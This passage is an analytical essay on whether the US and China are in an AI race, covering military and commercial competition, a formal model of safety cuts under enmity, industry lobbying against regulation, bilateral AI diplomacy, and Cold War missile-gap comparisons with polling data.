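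People usually cite the narrow gap between American and Chinese models as proof of a race. A close rival gives the leader more reason to hurry, so the gap is relevant to whether the two countries are reacting to each other. It is little evidence that they share a goal, since a company can follow closely because it wants customers or because copying is easy. It is also some evidence against a lasting advantage. Stanford's researchers found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which would not happen if being ahead made a laboratory pull further ahead. A believer in the dominance doctrine can answer that AI had not yet taken over enough of the research for this to happen. Developers in both countries now report that their own models are speeding up their work, so this answer will be tested.

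### Armies

Military AI comes closest to an ordinary arms race. The Chinese army's programme of "intelligentized" warfare and the Pentagon's AI programmes have much the same purpose, which is to see, decide and strike faster than the enemy. Mast's list of military uses includes intelligence, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and the modernisation of nuclear forces.

American officials also cite China as the reason to move faster. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, pointed to Chinese ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. According to ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, the defence act for 2026 rests on the premise that the United States must bring new technology into use faster than its competitors. Some of the pressure came from companies selling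 AI to the military. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. It is unclear what his figure included. Stanford's researchers put American private investment in 2025 at more than 20 times China's disclosed total, though that total is too low because it misses state funds.

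Any lead in military AI is likely to be temporary, as in other arms races. The technology also spreads to states outside the contest. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* includes a claim that Iran attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. If the claim is true, Chinese military AI is dangerous, but it could be dangerous whether or not Beijing wants AGI.

### Customers and factories

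American and Chinese companies clearly share a commercial goal, since they want the same customers for their models. Being first has brought little advantage. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Alibaba's Qwen has displaced Meta's Llama, once the standard choice among models that anyone can download. American companies still earn far more. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service, and the American coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese one. Such easy switching gives little support to Sacks's fear that whoever first supplies the world's AI will remain its supplier, although chips and data centres are harder to replace than models.

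Beijing talks most about the contest to spread AI through the economy. Chan described Chinese companies as "running several different AI races", over efficiency, adoption and robots. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most of the motives are domestic, such as growth and an ageing workforce, so Beijing would want much of this even if the United States did not exist. A Chinese hospital that uses AI well does not stop an American hospital from doing the same. The comparison with oil is misleading here, because any number of hospitals can run copies of the same model, while a barrel of oil used by one country is unavailable to the other.

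### Would Beijing keep to a limit?

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy published the most hardline recent case for treating the rivalry as real, Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Researchers at the institute had earlier attacked the action-reaction account of the nuclear arms race. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the two governments want incompatible world orders, that Beijing is planning to invade Taiwan, and that it would sign limits on AI intending to break them. They want the United States to deny China technology and go "as quickly as possible".

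Most of this concerns China's hostility and honesty, and a hostile, dishonest state might still not be trying to build AGI. Dodge and Hochberg describe the contest as one of industrial strength, in chips, talent and energy, so their argument does not rely on AGI. Their strongest recent example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, which had about thirty targets and succeeded against roughly four. The episode is good evidence of hostile intent, but it also shows that China did not need the best model of its own, because the spies used an American one.

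Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing proposes international rules for AI because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and wants to slow the leader down. This applies the inherent bad faith model to China, but they may still be right. The Soviet Union did expand its biological weapons programme after signing the ban, and a government that is behind has an obvious interest in a pause. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be harder to dismiss as insincere than a speech in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg would not accept that either, because they think inspectors could not tell whether a model used to draft contracts was also being used to write phishing emails.

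## What the claim of a race does to regulation, safety and diplomacy

Beijing does not seem to be trying to reach AGI first, but it might start if American officials keep acting as though it were, spending more and relaxing rules in order to win. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States wanted a decisive advantage over them, and could then begin the national effort that the Americans had wrongly believed was under way. Each of these steps would have to happen for the claim of a race to make itself true. Transformer warns of such a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Rendall and colleagues fear one too.

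### From the claim to American spending

Most American spending on AI comes from companies, which compete mainly with one another, so China probably explains little of it.

Military budgets are a better place to look for an effect of the race claim. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but the request for 2025 was still about $1.8 billion, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the defence budget. The 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, but most of that was for drones, so it cannot be compared with the earlier figures. Chatham House puts the Pentagon's contracts with large technology companies from 2018 to 2022 at about $53 billion, though much of that was presumably for ordinary computing. By 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also signed deals to supply the American military with AI.

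Officials and contractors regularly gave China as the reason for spending more, but other things changed in the same years. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the war made drones and automated targeting look urgent. ChatGPT came out that November, and organisations of every kind began buying AI. Chatham House also names the German company Helsing and Finland's ICEYE among the newer firms hoping to gain from higher defence spending, and their governments worry far more about Russia than about China. So the United States would probably have bought a good deal of military AI even without a Chinese rival. A few annual totals are not enough to separate China's effect from the others.

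The growth in spending could itself draw more countries into the AI race. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes how current trends could lead to a race with more contestants and a stronger focus on security.

### How Beijing reads it and responds

There is a little direct testimony about how Chinese readers react to American talk of a race. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on technology policy, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but the effect is plausible, since officials anywhere find it harder to argue for caution when a rival has announced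 that it means to win.

Chinese officials also use competitive language. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing technological hegemony. He spoke nine months after the chip controls, so he may have been reacting to them and not to talk of a race. But in 2018, four years before the controls, Xi had told the Politburo to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies.

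China's response has been clearest in chips, where American restrictions had much more effect than American speeches. Its response in regulation is harder to interpret. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement that companies obtain licences in advance, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks such leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. But the final rules kept security assessments and controls on political content, and a government that simply wanted economic growth might have relaxed the draft in the same way.

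Americans have warned of a Chinese AGI project since 2017, but Beijing has not visibly responded. This is weak evidence against the idea that talk of a race can start one, because AGI seemed remote for most of those years. Such talk may frighten a rival only once AGI looks close.

### A model of enmity and safety

A race could be dangerous even if every developer wanted to avoid a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

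A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

If the rival is ahead and would win with a 0.9 chance of a safe outcome, a lagging team that lets it win can expect 0.9(1 − e). If the lagging team instead cuts its own safety to s and wins as a result, it can expect s. The team therefore does better by cutting safety as long as s stays above 0.9(1 − e).

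| Enmity, e | Value of letting the rival win | Risk of disaster the lagging team would run in order to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | up to 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | up to 55% |
| 1 | 0 | anything short of certainty |

The leader has to allow for this. Suppose it is 0.2 ahead in capability and its safety is 0.9. To overtake it, the lagging team must cut its own safety to just under 0.7. At an e of 0.2 this is not worth doing, because letting the leader win is worth 0.72. At an e of 0.5 it is well worth doing, so the leader has to cut its own safety until the lagging team no longer gains by overtaking. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by e, which here is 0.4. The leader still wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. At an e of 1 the chance is 80 per cent.

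An enemy image affects the model through e, a team's opinion of how bad a rival's victory would be. The model works the same way whether or not that opinion is right. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", which puts e near 1. e could be above 1 if a team preferred a disaster to a rival's success, but Armstrong and colleagues left that case out.

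Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Wang had paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity (e) of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing about capabilities and a 42 per cent risk if they know everyone's. Teams that know they are close have the most reason to cut corners on safety. Public tests of American and Chinese models now provide much of this knowledge. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build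 the trust an agreement would need.

The model leaves out a great deal. A team cannot raise its capability by spending more, though a race consists mostly of spending. Safety work only slows a team down, whereas in reality a company can lose customers if its AI is unreliable. All teams feel the same enmity towards each other, so the model cannot represent an American company that fears China more than it fears its American competitors. The teams cannot bargain, and no government can impose a rule on all of them. Nobody has measured e, so the percentages illustrate an incentive and are not forecasts.

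### China as an argument against rules

A law binding all American companies could stop them from cutting corners to beat one another, but companies have often cited competition with China to oppose such laws. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors.

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful AI models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used.

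Companies used the argument again in early 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI tied all its proposals, including looser copyright limits on training data, to China. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove obstacles to rapid deployment, but also to get better at testing powerful models for security risks.

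In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a campaign committee that raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two committees of its own. It also funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements saying the United States was in an AI race with China.

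The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on export controls.

The evidence that companies use this argument is stronger than the evidence that it works. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Fear of China has also led to regulation, including chip export controls that are among the strictest rules any AI company faces.

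In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether dropping the rules would help a country win it. It would help only if the resulting lead lasted, the rules slowed developers down significantly, and the extra speed did more for national security than the lost oversight would have.

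Abiri doubts that leads last, for much the same reasons as other critics of the dominance doctrine. Abiri also argues that rules need not slow developers much, citing research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Evidence from industries such as car making is a poor guide to AI laboratories, though, and the effect depends on the rule. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If a law delays each release by a month for testing, while engineers carry on building the next model, the lead falls to five months and stays there. If a law slows the research itself by a tenth, the lead disappears in five years. People who argue about "regulation" in general may be talking about laws with very different effects on the lead.

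Abiri argues that weaker oversight gives adversaries better tools for disinformation and cyberattacks, and eventually for biological weapons. The espionage campaign that relied on Anthropic's Claude supports part of this argument.

### Three risks and the case for keeping a lead

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would be dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI.

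War could come from miscalculation, because a rival's AI is hard to measure and both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would add to the existing danger of war there.

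They regard loss of control as potentially the worst of the three. A race would leave less time to work out how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and would divert people and money from that work. It would also make Chinese and American researchers less able to share what they learn. The least cautious developer might then decide the outcome for everyone.

The usual reply is that one-sided restraint would hand the lead to a worse government. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a pause would give power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Dodge and Hochberg think even a joint agreement would have this effect, because they expect Beijing to cheat. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead could make AI safer, because a country well ahead could "cash in" some of its lead and spend the extra months on safety. The enmity model supports this argument. When enmity (e) is 0.5, a leader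 who is 0.4 ahead can keep its safety at 0.8, compared with 0.4 for a leader who is only 0.2 ahead.

Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan works only if the government wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The plan also depends on China not going to war to prevent the United States from reaching superintelligence.

Another difficulty is that no single company holds the lead over China, and a laboratory that paused alone would lose its place to an American competitor. Companies can still choose to wait. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But to use much of its lead to slow down, the United States would need a rule that bound all its laboratories, and lobbyists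 have used the claim of a race to oppose such rules.

The argument against one-sided restraint is strongest against a long American pause and much weaker against measures that would barely slow development. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States do more research on controlling AI and give the results away, just as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But some methods for making a model safer also make it more useful, so giving them away could help Chinese companies compete.

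### Does race talk block cooperation?

Transformer argues that talk of a race is undermining international cooperation on AI, but such talk did not stop the United States and China from agreeing to start a dialogue in May 2026, when American officials were describing a race in unusually strong terms. The two governments had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in Beijing. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anthropic had recently withheld a model called Mythos from the public because hackers could have exploited it, so the two governments had a new danger in common.

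The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg reports that Bessent also proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. In the same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Race talk evidently does not rule out cooperation, since Bessent had said in June that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, and three months later he was arranging a way for the two countries to warn each other.

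The claim of a race may still limit what governments can agree on. The incident channel and the planned exchange of testing methods would hardly slow either country down. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise about military decisions that Bessent reported would work. Nothing made public so far limits computing power or lets inspectors into a laboratory.

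Trump gave the race as a reason for holding back. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said in September, according to CBS News. This is unusually direct evidence that the idea of a race constrains American diplomacy. But Trump also opposes most AI regulation at home, and in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so he might have refused binding limits even if China had been far behind.

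Talk of a race can also make it risky for American politicians to have contact with Chinese experts. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for more cooperation on AI rules. The head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

In November, disputes over chips and quarrels within the American government seem to have harmed diplomacy more than talk of a race did. China threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rules, and Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some Nvidia exports. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan says that talks on AI safety have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing sees the infighting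 and does not know whom to talk to. Xi and Trump nevertheless promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that the two governments discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. Instead, they held the first AI session within the trade negotiations, where chips and tariffs are hard to keep out. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue may stop as well.

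## Where the Cold War comparison holds and where it fails

The phrase "AI cold war" suggests that the dispute between Washington and Beijing repeats the one between Washington and Moscow. A 2018 *Wired* article launched the phrase and traced it to an essay on the dangers of AI that Henry Kissinger had published in The Atlantic that year. To see how scholars use it, He and Heeks searched two academic databases and kept 62 publications, none later than 2024, that applied it to relations between states. In an earlier version of the review, they counted 12 scholarly sources containing the phrase in 2019 and 24 in 2023. Outside universities, the phrase was too common for them to survey systematically.

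Writers who accept the phrase argue that AI has both military and civilian uses, that it is harder to keep within borders than a missile, and that governments and arms companies have invested heavily in it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States might take its military superiority for granted, as the Royal Navy did with the aircraft carrier. These are good reasons to treat AI as a matter of national security, but they are weaker evidence that China resembles the Soviet Union, since Britain and Israel also build military AI and nobody calls that a cold war.

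Critics of the phrase complain that it exaggerates Chinese abilities, serves technology companies and defence contractors, and does harm. The complaint about exaggeration has become less convincing, though it is stronger for chips. One critic counted 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, and He and Heeks add that a 2024 index of how ready governments were for AI ranked China 23rd in the world. Within two years the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones, so the index was a poor guide to who could build AI.

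Companies' lobbying is strong evidence that they use talk of a race, but they are not the only ones who do. Zeng, cited by He and Heeks, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

Most of the harms that critics list, such as talk of a race bringing one about, are still predictions, but the harm to Chinese-American researchers is not. Critics accused the China Initiative, a federal programme that investigated scientists for hidden ties to China, of racial profiling. Chinese-American researchers said that fear of it made them consider leaving the country or giving up federal grants. Hostility to a rival does not always spread to people at home in this way. In *The Polls* (1983), Tom Smith collected decades of American survey results on the Soviet Union and communism. Dislike of the Soviet Union rose sharply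 between 1973 and 1982, but the share of Americans who would let a Communist give a speech in their town fell only from 61 to 58 per cent.

### The two images in the polls

Most of the Soviet figures below come from Smith, and the 1990 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Citizens Worry About United Germany* (1990). Most of the figures on China come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). The figure on China's aims comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, and the figure on AI is a Pew result that the Russian state agency Sputnik reported.

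| What pollsters asked Americans | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Do you like it? | Unfavourable: 91% in September 1954, 30% in July 1973, 73% in January 1980 | Unfavourable: 36% in 2011, 83% in 2023, 71% in March 2026 |
| What does it want? | Global domination: 69% in September 1981, including 34% who thought it would risk a major war | A dominant role in the world: 78% in 2026 |
| Who is ahead? | United States weaker militarily 44%, stronger 9%, in January 1982 | China ahead in AI 36%, United States ahead 12%, in June 2026 |
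| What is the relationship? | Friendly 68%, unfriendly 22%, enemies 3%, in May 1990 | Competitor 60%, enemy 28%, partner 10%, in January 2026 |

The Cold War and Pew figures for dislike are less comparable than they look. The Cold War question offered a scale from +5 to −5, and people near the middle counted as "mixed". Pew's question has no mixed category, so someone who mildly dislikes China counts as unfavourable. In 2026 only 29 per cent chose "very unfavorable". Pew also moved from telephone to online polling in 2020, so the 2011 figure is not strictly comparable with the later ones.

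The questions about aims differ too. Wanting "a dominant role in the world" is milder than seeking global domination at the risk of war, and would fairly describe what most American presidents have wanted for their own country. Americans also worry more about China's economic power (56 per cent) than its military power (29 per cent).

A minority of Americans, mostly older and Republican, see China as an outright enemy. Silver and Clancy (2026) report in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* that 55 per cent of Republicans aged 50 or over called China an enemy, compared with 10 per cent of Democrats under 50.

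The public's image of a rival also changes faster than Dulles's did. In January 2022, 35 per cent of Americans called China an enemy. That share fell to 25 per cent in the spring and rose to 38 per cent the following spring. Russia invaded Ukraine between the first two polls, which may have made China look mild by comparison. In *Red in the Morning*, Smith reports that the share of Americans who gave Russia the lowest possible rating fell from 45 per cent in 1982 to 27.5 per cent in 1986, before Gorbachev had signed any missile treaty.

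Americans who distrusted Moscow often wanted agreements with it anyway. In September 1979, 71 per cent said the Russians could not be trusted to keep agreements that relaxed tensions, but 62 per cent favoured a new agreement limiting nuclear weapons.

Chinese opinion of the United States is about as hostile as American opinion of China. Zeller, Sexton and Liu's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents in the survey wave ending on 1 January 2026 agreed that the United States threatened China's national security, up from 61 per cent the previous summer. In the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 79 per cent said the United States was trying to contain China's rise.

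Most Americans think China wants to dominate and most Chinese think America wants to hold them down, which is close to a mirror image. But this mutual suspicion is less ideological than in the Soviet case. Of the Chinese who felt threatened, 83 per cent named Taiwan and 80 per cent American economic influence, while only 31 per cent named American political values. Of all respondents, 68 per cent saw a common interest in technological innovation.

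Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues were polling for *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* when China and the United States announced a tariff deal on 12 May 2025. Before the deal, 13 per cent of Chinese respondents called the United States a friend, and afterwards 20 per cent did. With about a thousand respondents in all, the rise is only slightly more than chance could explain.

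People in China may censor their answers, as Soviet citizens presumably did. Polls of Soviet citizens also came late. What Newsweek called the first simultaneous poll of both publics dates from December 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Poll Finds Positive Feelings*. By then 81 per cent of Soviet respondents felt friendly towards Americans, though 58 per cent had negative feelings about the American government. For the worst years of the Cold War, there is little to compare with today's Chinese polls except evidence like Bronfenbrenner's conversations.

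### The two claims feature by feature

The missile gap and the AI race claim have the same four parts.

| Feature | Missile gap, 1957–61 | AI race claim, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The Soviet Union will soon be far ahead in long-range missiles | The United States is ahead, but only just, and may lose its lead |
| Deadline | The early 1960s | The arrival of AGI, which many put within a few years |
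| Moral contrast | The free world against communism | Democracy against censorship, or a "superhero" against a "supervillain" |
| Remedy, and who sells it | More missiles and bombers, from the Air Force and its contractors | Data centres, lighter rules, military AI and changes to chip controls, from AI laboratories, chipmakers and investors |

The deadline matters most, because it makes people act before anyone can check whether the gap is real. Kennedy won the 1960 election months before satellites showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. But the missile-gap forecasts included a number and a year, so they could be tested. People who warn of losing the AI race seldom give either, and they do not agree on what would count as AGI.

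RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) mentions other gaps with China that have worried Americans, including hypersonic missiles and microelectronics. Its title refers to *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general worries that the Soviet Union will have better mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that assessments of Chinese AI risk repeating the missile-gap error. His warning carries some weight because his old job gave him good reason to stress how far ahead China might be.

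A claim can have all four features and still be right about the danger. Churchill's warnings about the German air force in the 1930s had all four. Some of his figures were too high and British aircraft makers profited, but war with Germany did come. By the early 1970s, about ten years after the false alarm over a missile gap, the Soviet Union did have more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

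Some American alarm about China has also been justified. The Belfer Center's *The Great Military Rivalry* (2021) says that in 1996, after Chinese missile tests near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carriers and China backed down. China has since deployed missiles that could sink carriers that close to its coast. Anyone who predicted such missiles in 1996 was right, though they have not been tested against a carrier in war.

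The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the Soviet Union never matched American technology but that China might. That forecast looks right so far for AI models. The Cold War comparison can therefore make China look like an easier rival than it is.

### Where the two cases differ

Satellites could settle the question of a missile gap within a few months because launchers can be seen and counted. Nothing can settle the question as quickly for unreleased AI models. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the security specialist Carlos Perez says the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. A mistaken belief about Chinese AI could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. It might also matter less at first, because armed forces take years to absorb AI, whereas a missile is dangerous as soon as its crew can launch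 it.

**Openness.** Outsiders know far more about China's released models than Eisenhower's analysts knew about Soviet missiles, because anyone can download many of the leading ones and test them. This should make exaggeration harder, and among analysts it probably does. But in June 2026 three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought their own country was, even though nearly every test put American models in front. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar impression elsewhere. In a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, most thought China more capable than the United States but less trustworthy. Openness may even strengthen the belief that China is ahead, since free models reach people who never see a test score.

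**Private companies.** In 1960 the Air Force estimated the threat and its contractors built what it ordered. AI companies build the technology and also know the most about how far ahead they are. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the host asked staff from the two companies how big the gap with China was. They may well have been the best people to ask, but both companies have a stake in the answer.

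During the missile gap, the Army and Navy could challenge the Air Force's figures in the official estimates. Nvidia and Anthropic similarly disagree about China, but neither has to show its evidence. Government testing centres such as CAISI are a better check on their claims.

American companies sold little to the Soviet bloc, so hostility towards Moscow cost them little. Chinese and American companies lose a great deal when relations sour, and many lobby for calm. Kafura and colleagues found that 71 per cent of Chinese thought trade with the United States did more to strengthen their country's security than to weaken it. But trade also gives each government ways to hurt the other without force, as the quarrels over chips and rare earths show. I expect a rivalry of this kind to have more small crises than the Cold War did, and more people with a reason to end them.

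The chip supply chain runs through third countries (the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea) that need not share Washington's goals. South Korea's presidential adviser on AI promotes a "sovereign" Korean system, and He and Heeks describe governments in Southeast Asia hedging over whether to let Huawei build their phone networks.

Southeast Asians are almost evenly divided between China and the United States. In an annual survey on which power they would choose if they had to, they chose China in 2024, the United States in 2025 and China again in 2026, each time by less than five points, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*. American policymakers who treat other countries as members of a bloc are likely to overestimate how long those countries will stay in it.

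Nuclear weapons threatened their owners mainly because a rival might fire back, whereas a country could win the AI race and still lose control of its own AI. Many Americans take this risk seriously. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

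CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but also to develop it faster than China.

Chinese respondents seem more worried about rivalry with the United States than about uncontrolled AI. In the survey by the Center for International Security and Strategy, 60 per cent rated strategic competition with the United States a high threat to China, and 30 per cent gave uncontrolled advanced AI the same rating.

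### Questions to ask of a gap claim

The missile gap suggests some questions that people can ask of a gap claim without seeing any secrets:

1. Is the claim about what the rival has, or about what it could build?
2. What does the comparison leave out? Talk of a missile gap often left out American bombers and submarines.
3. Who has seen the same evidence and disagrees? The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) notes that officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts.
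4. What would investigators expect to find if the claim were true, and have they found it?
5. Would the people offering the remedy want it anyway? McNamara still recommended a large missile force after the gap had vanished.

One claim to test them on is that China already leads the United States in AI, which over a third of Americans believe, according to Seth (2026), *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

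The claim is about the present, so people can test it. It leaves out computing power, where the United States is far ahead. China does lead in downloads of open models, so the claim would be true if limited to that.

Testers disagree about how far American models lead, but even Stanford's researchers, who thought the gap had nearly closed, ranked an American model first.

China could be hiding a better AI model than American laboratories have. But training one would probably take a great many chips in one place, and there is no public sign that China has gathered them. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence than the absence of Soviet launch sites was in 1960, because a data centre is easier to disguise than a missile force. American laboratories also have unreleased models, so secrecy alone is no reason to think China is ahead.

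As for the remedy, American companies would want more data centres and lighter rules whatever China did.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that China leads. It better supports the more modest claim that Chinese laboratories are some months behind and could catch up if they had enough chips. But like the forecasts of the late 1950s, this claim is partly about what a rival could do, and its accuracy depends on how many chips Chinese factories make.
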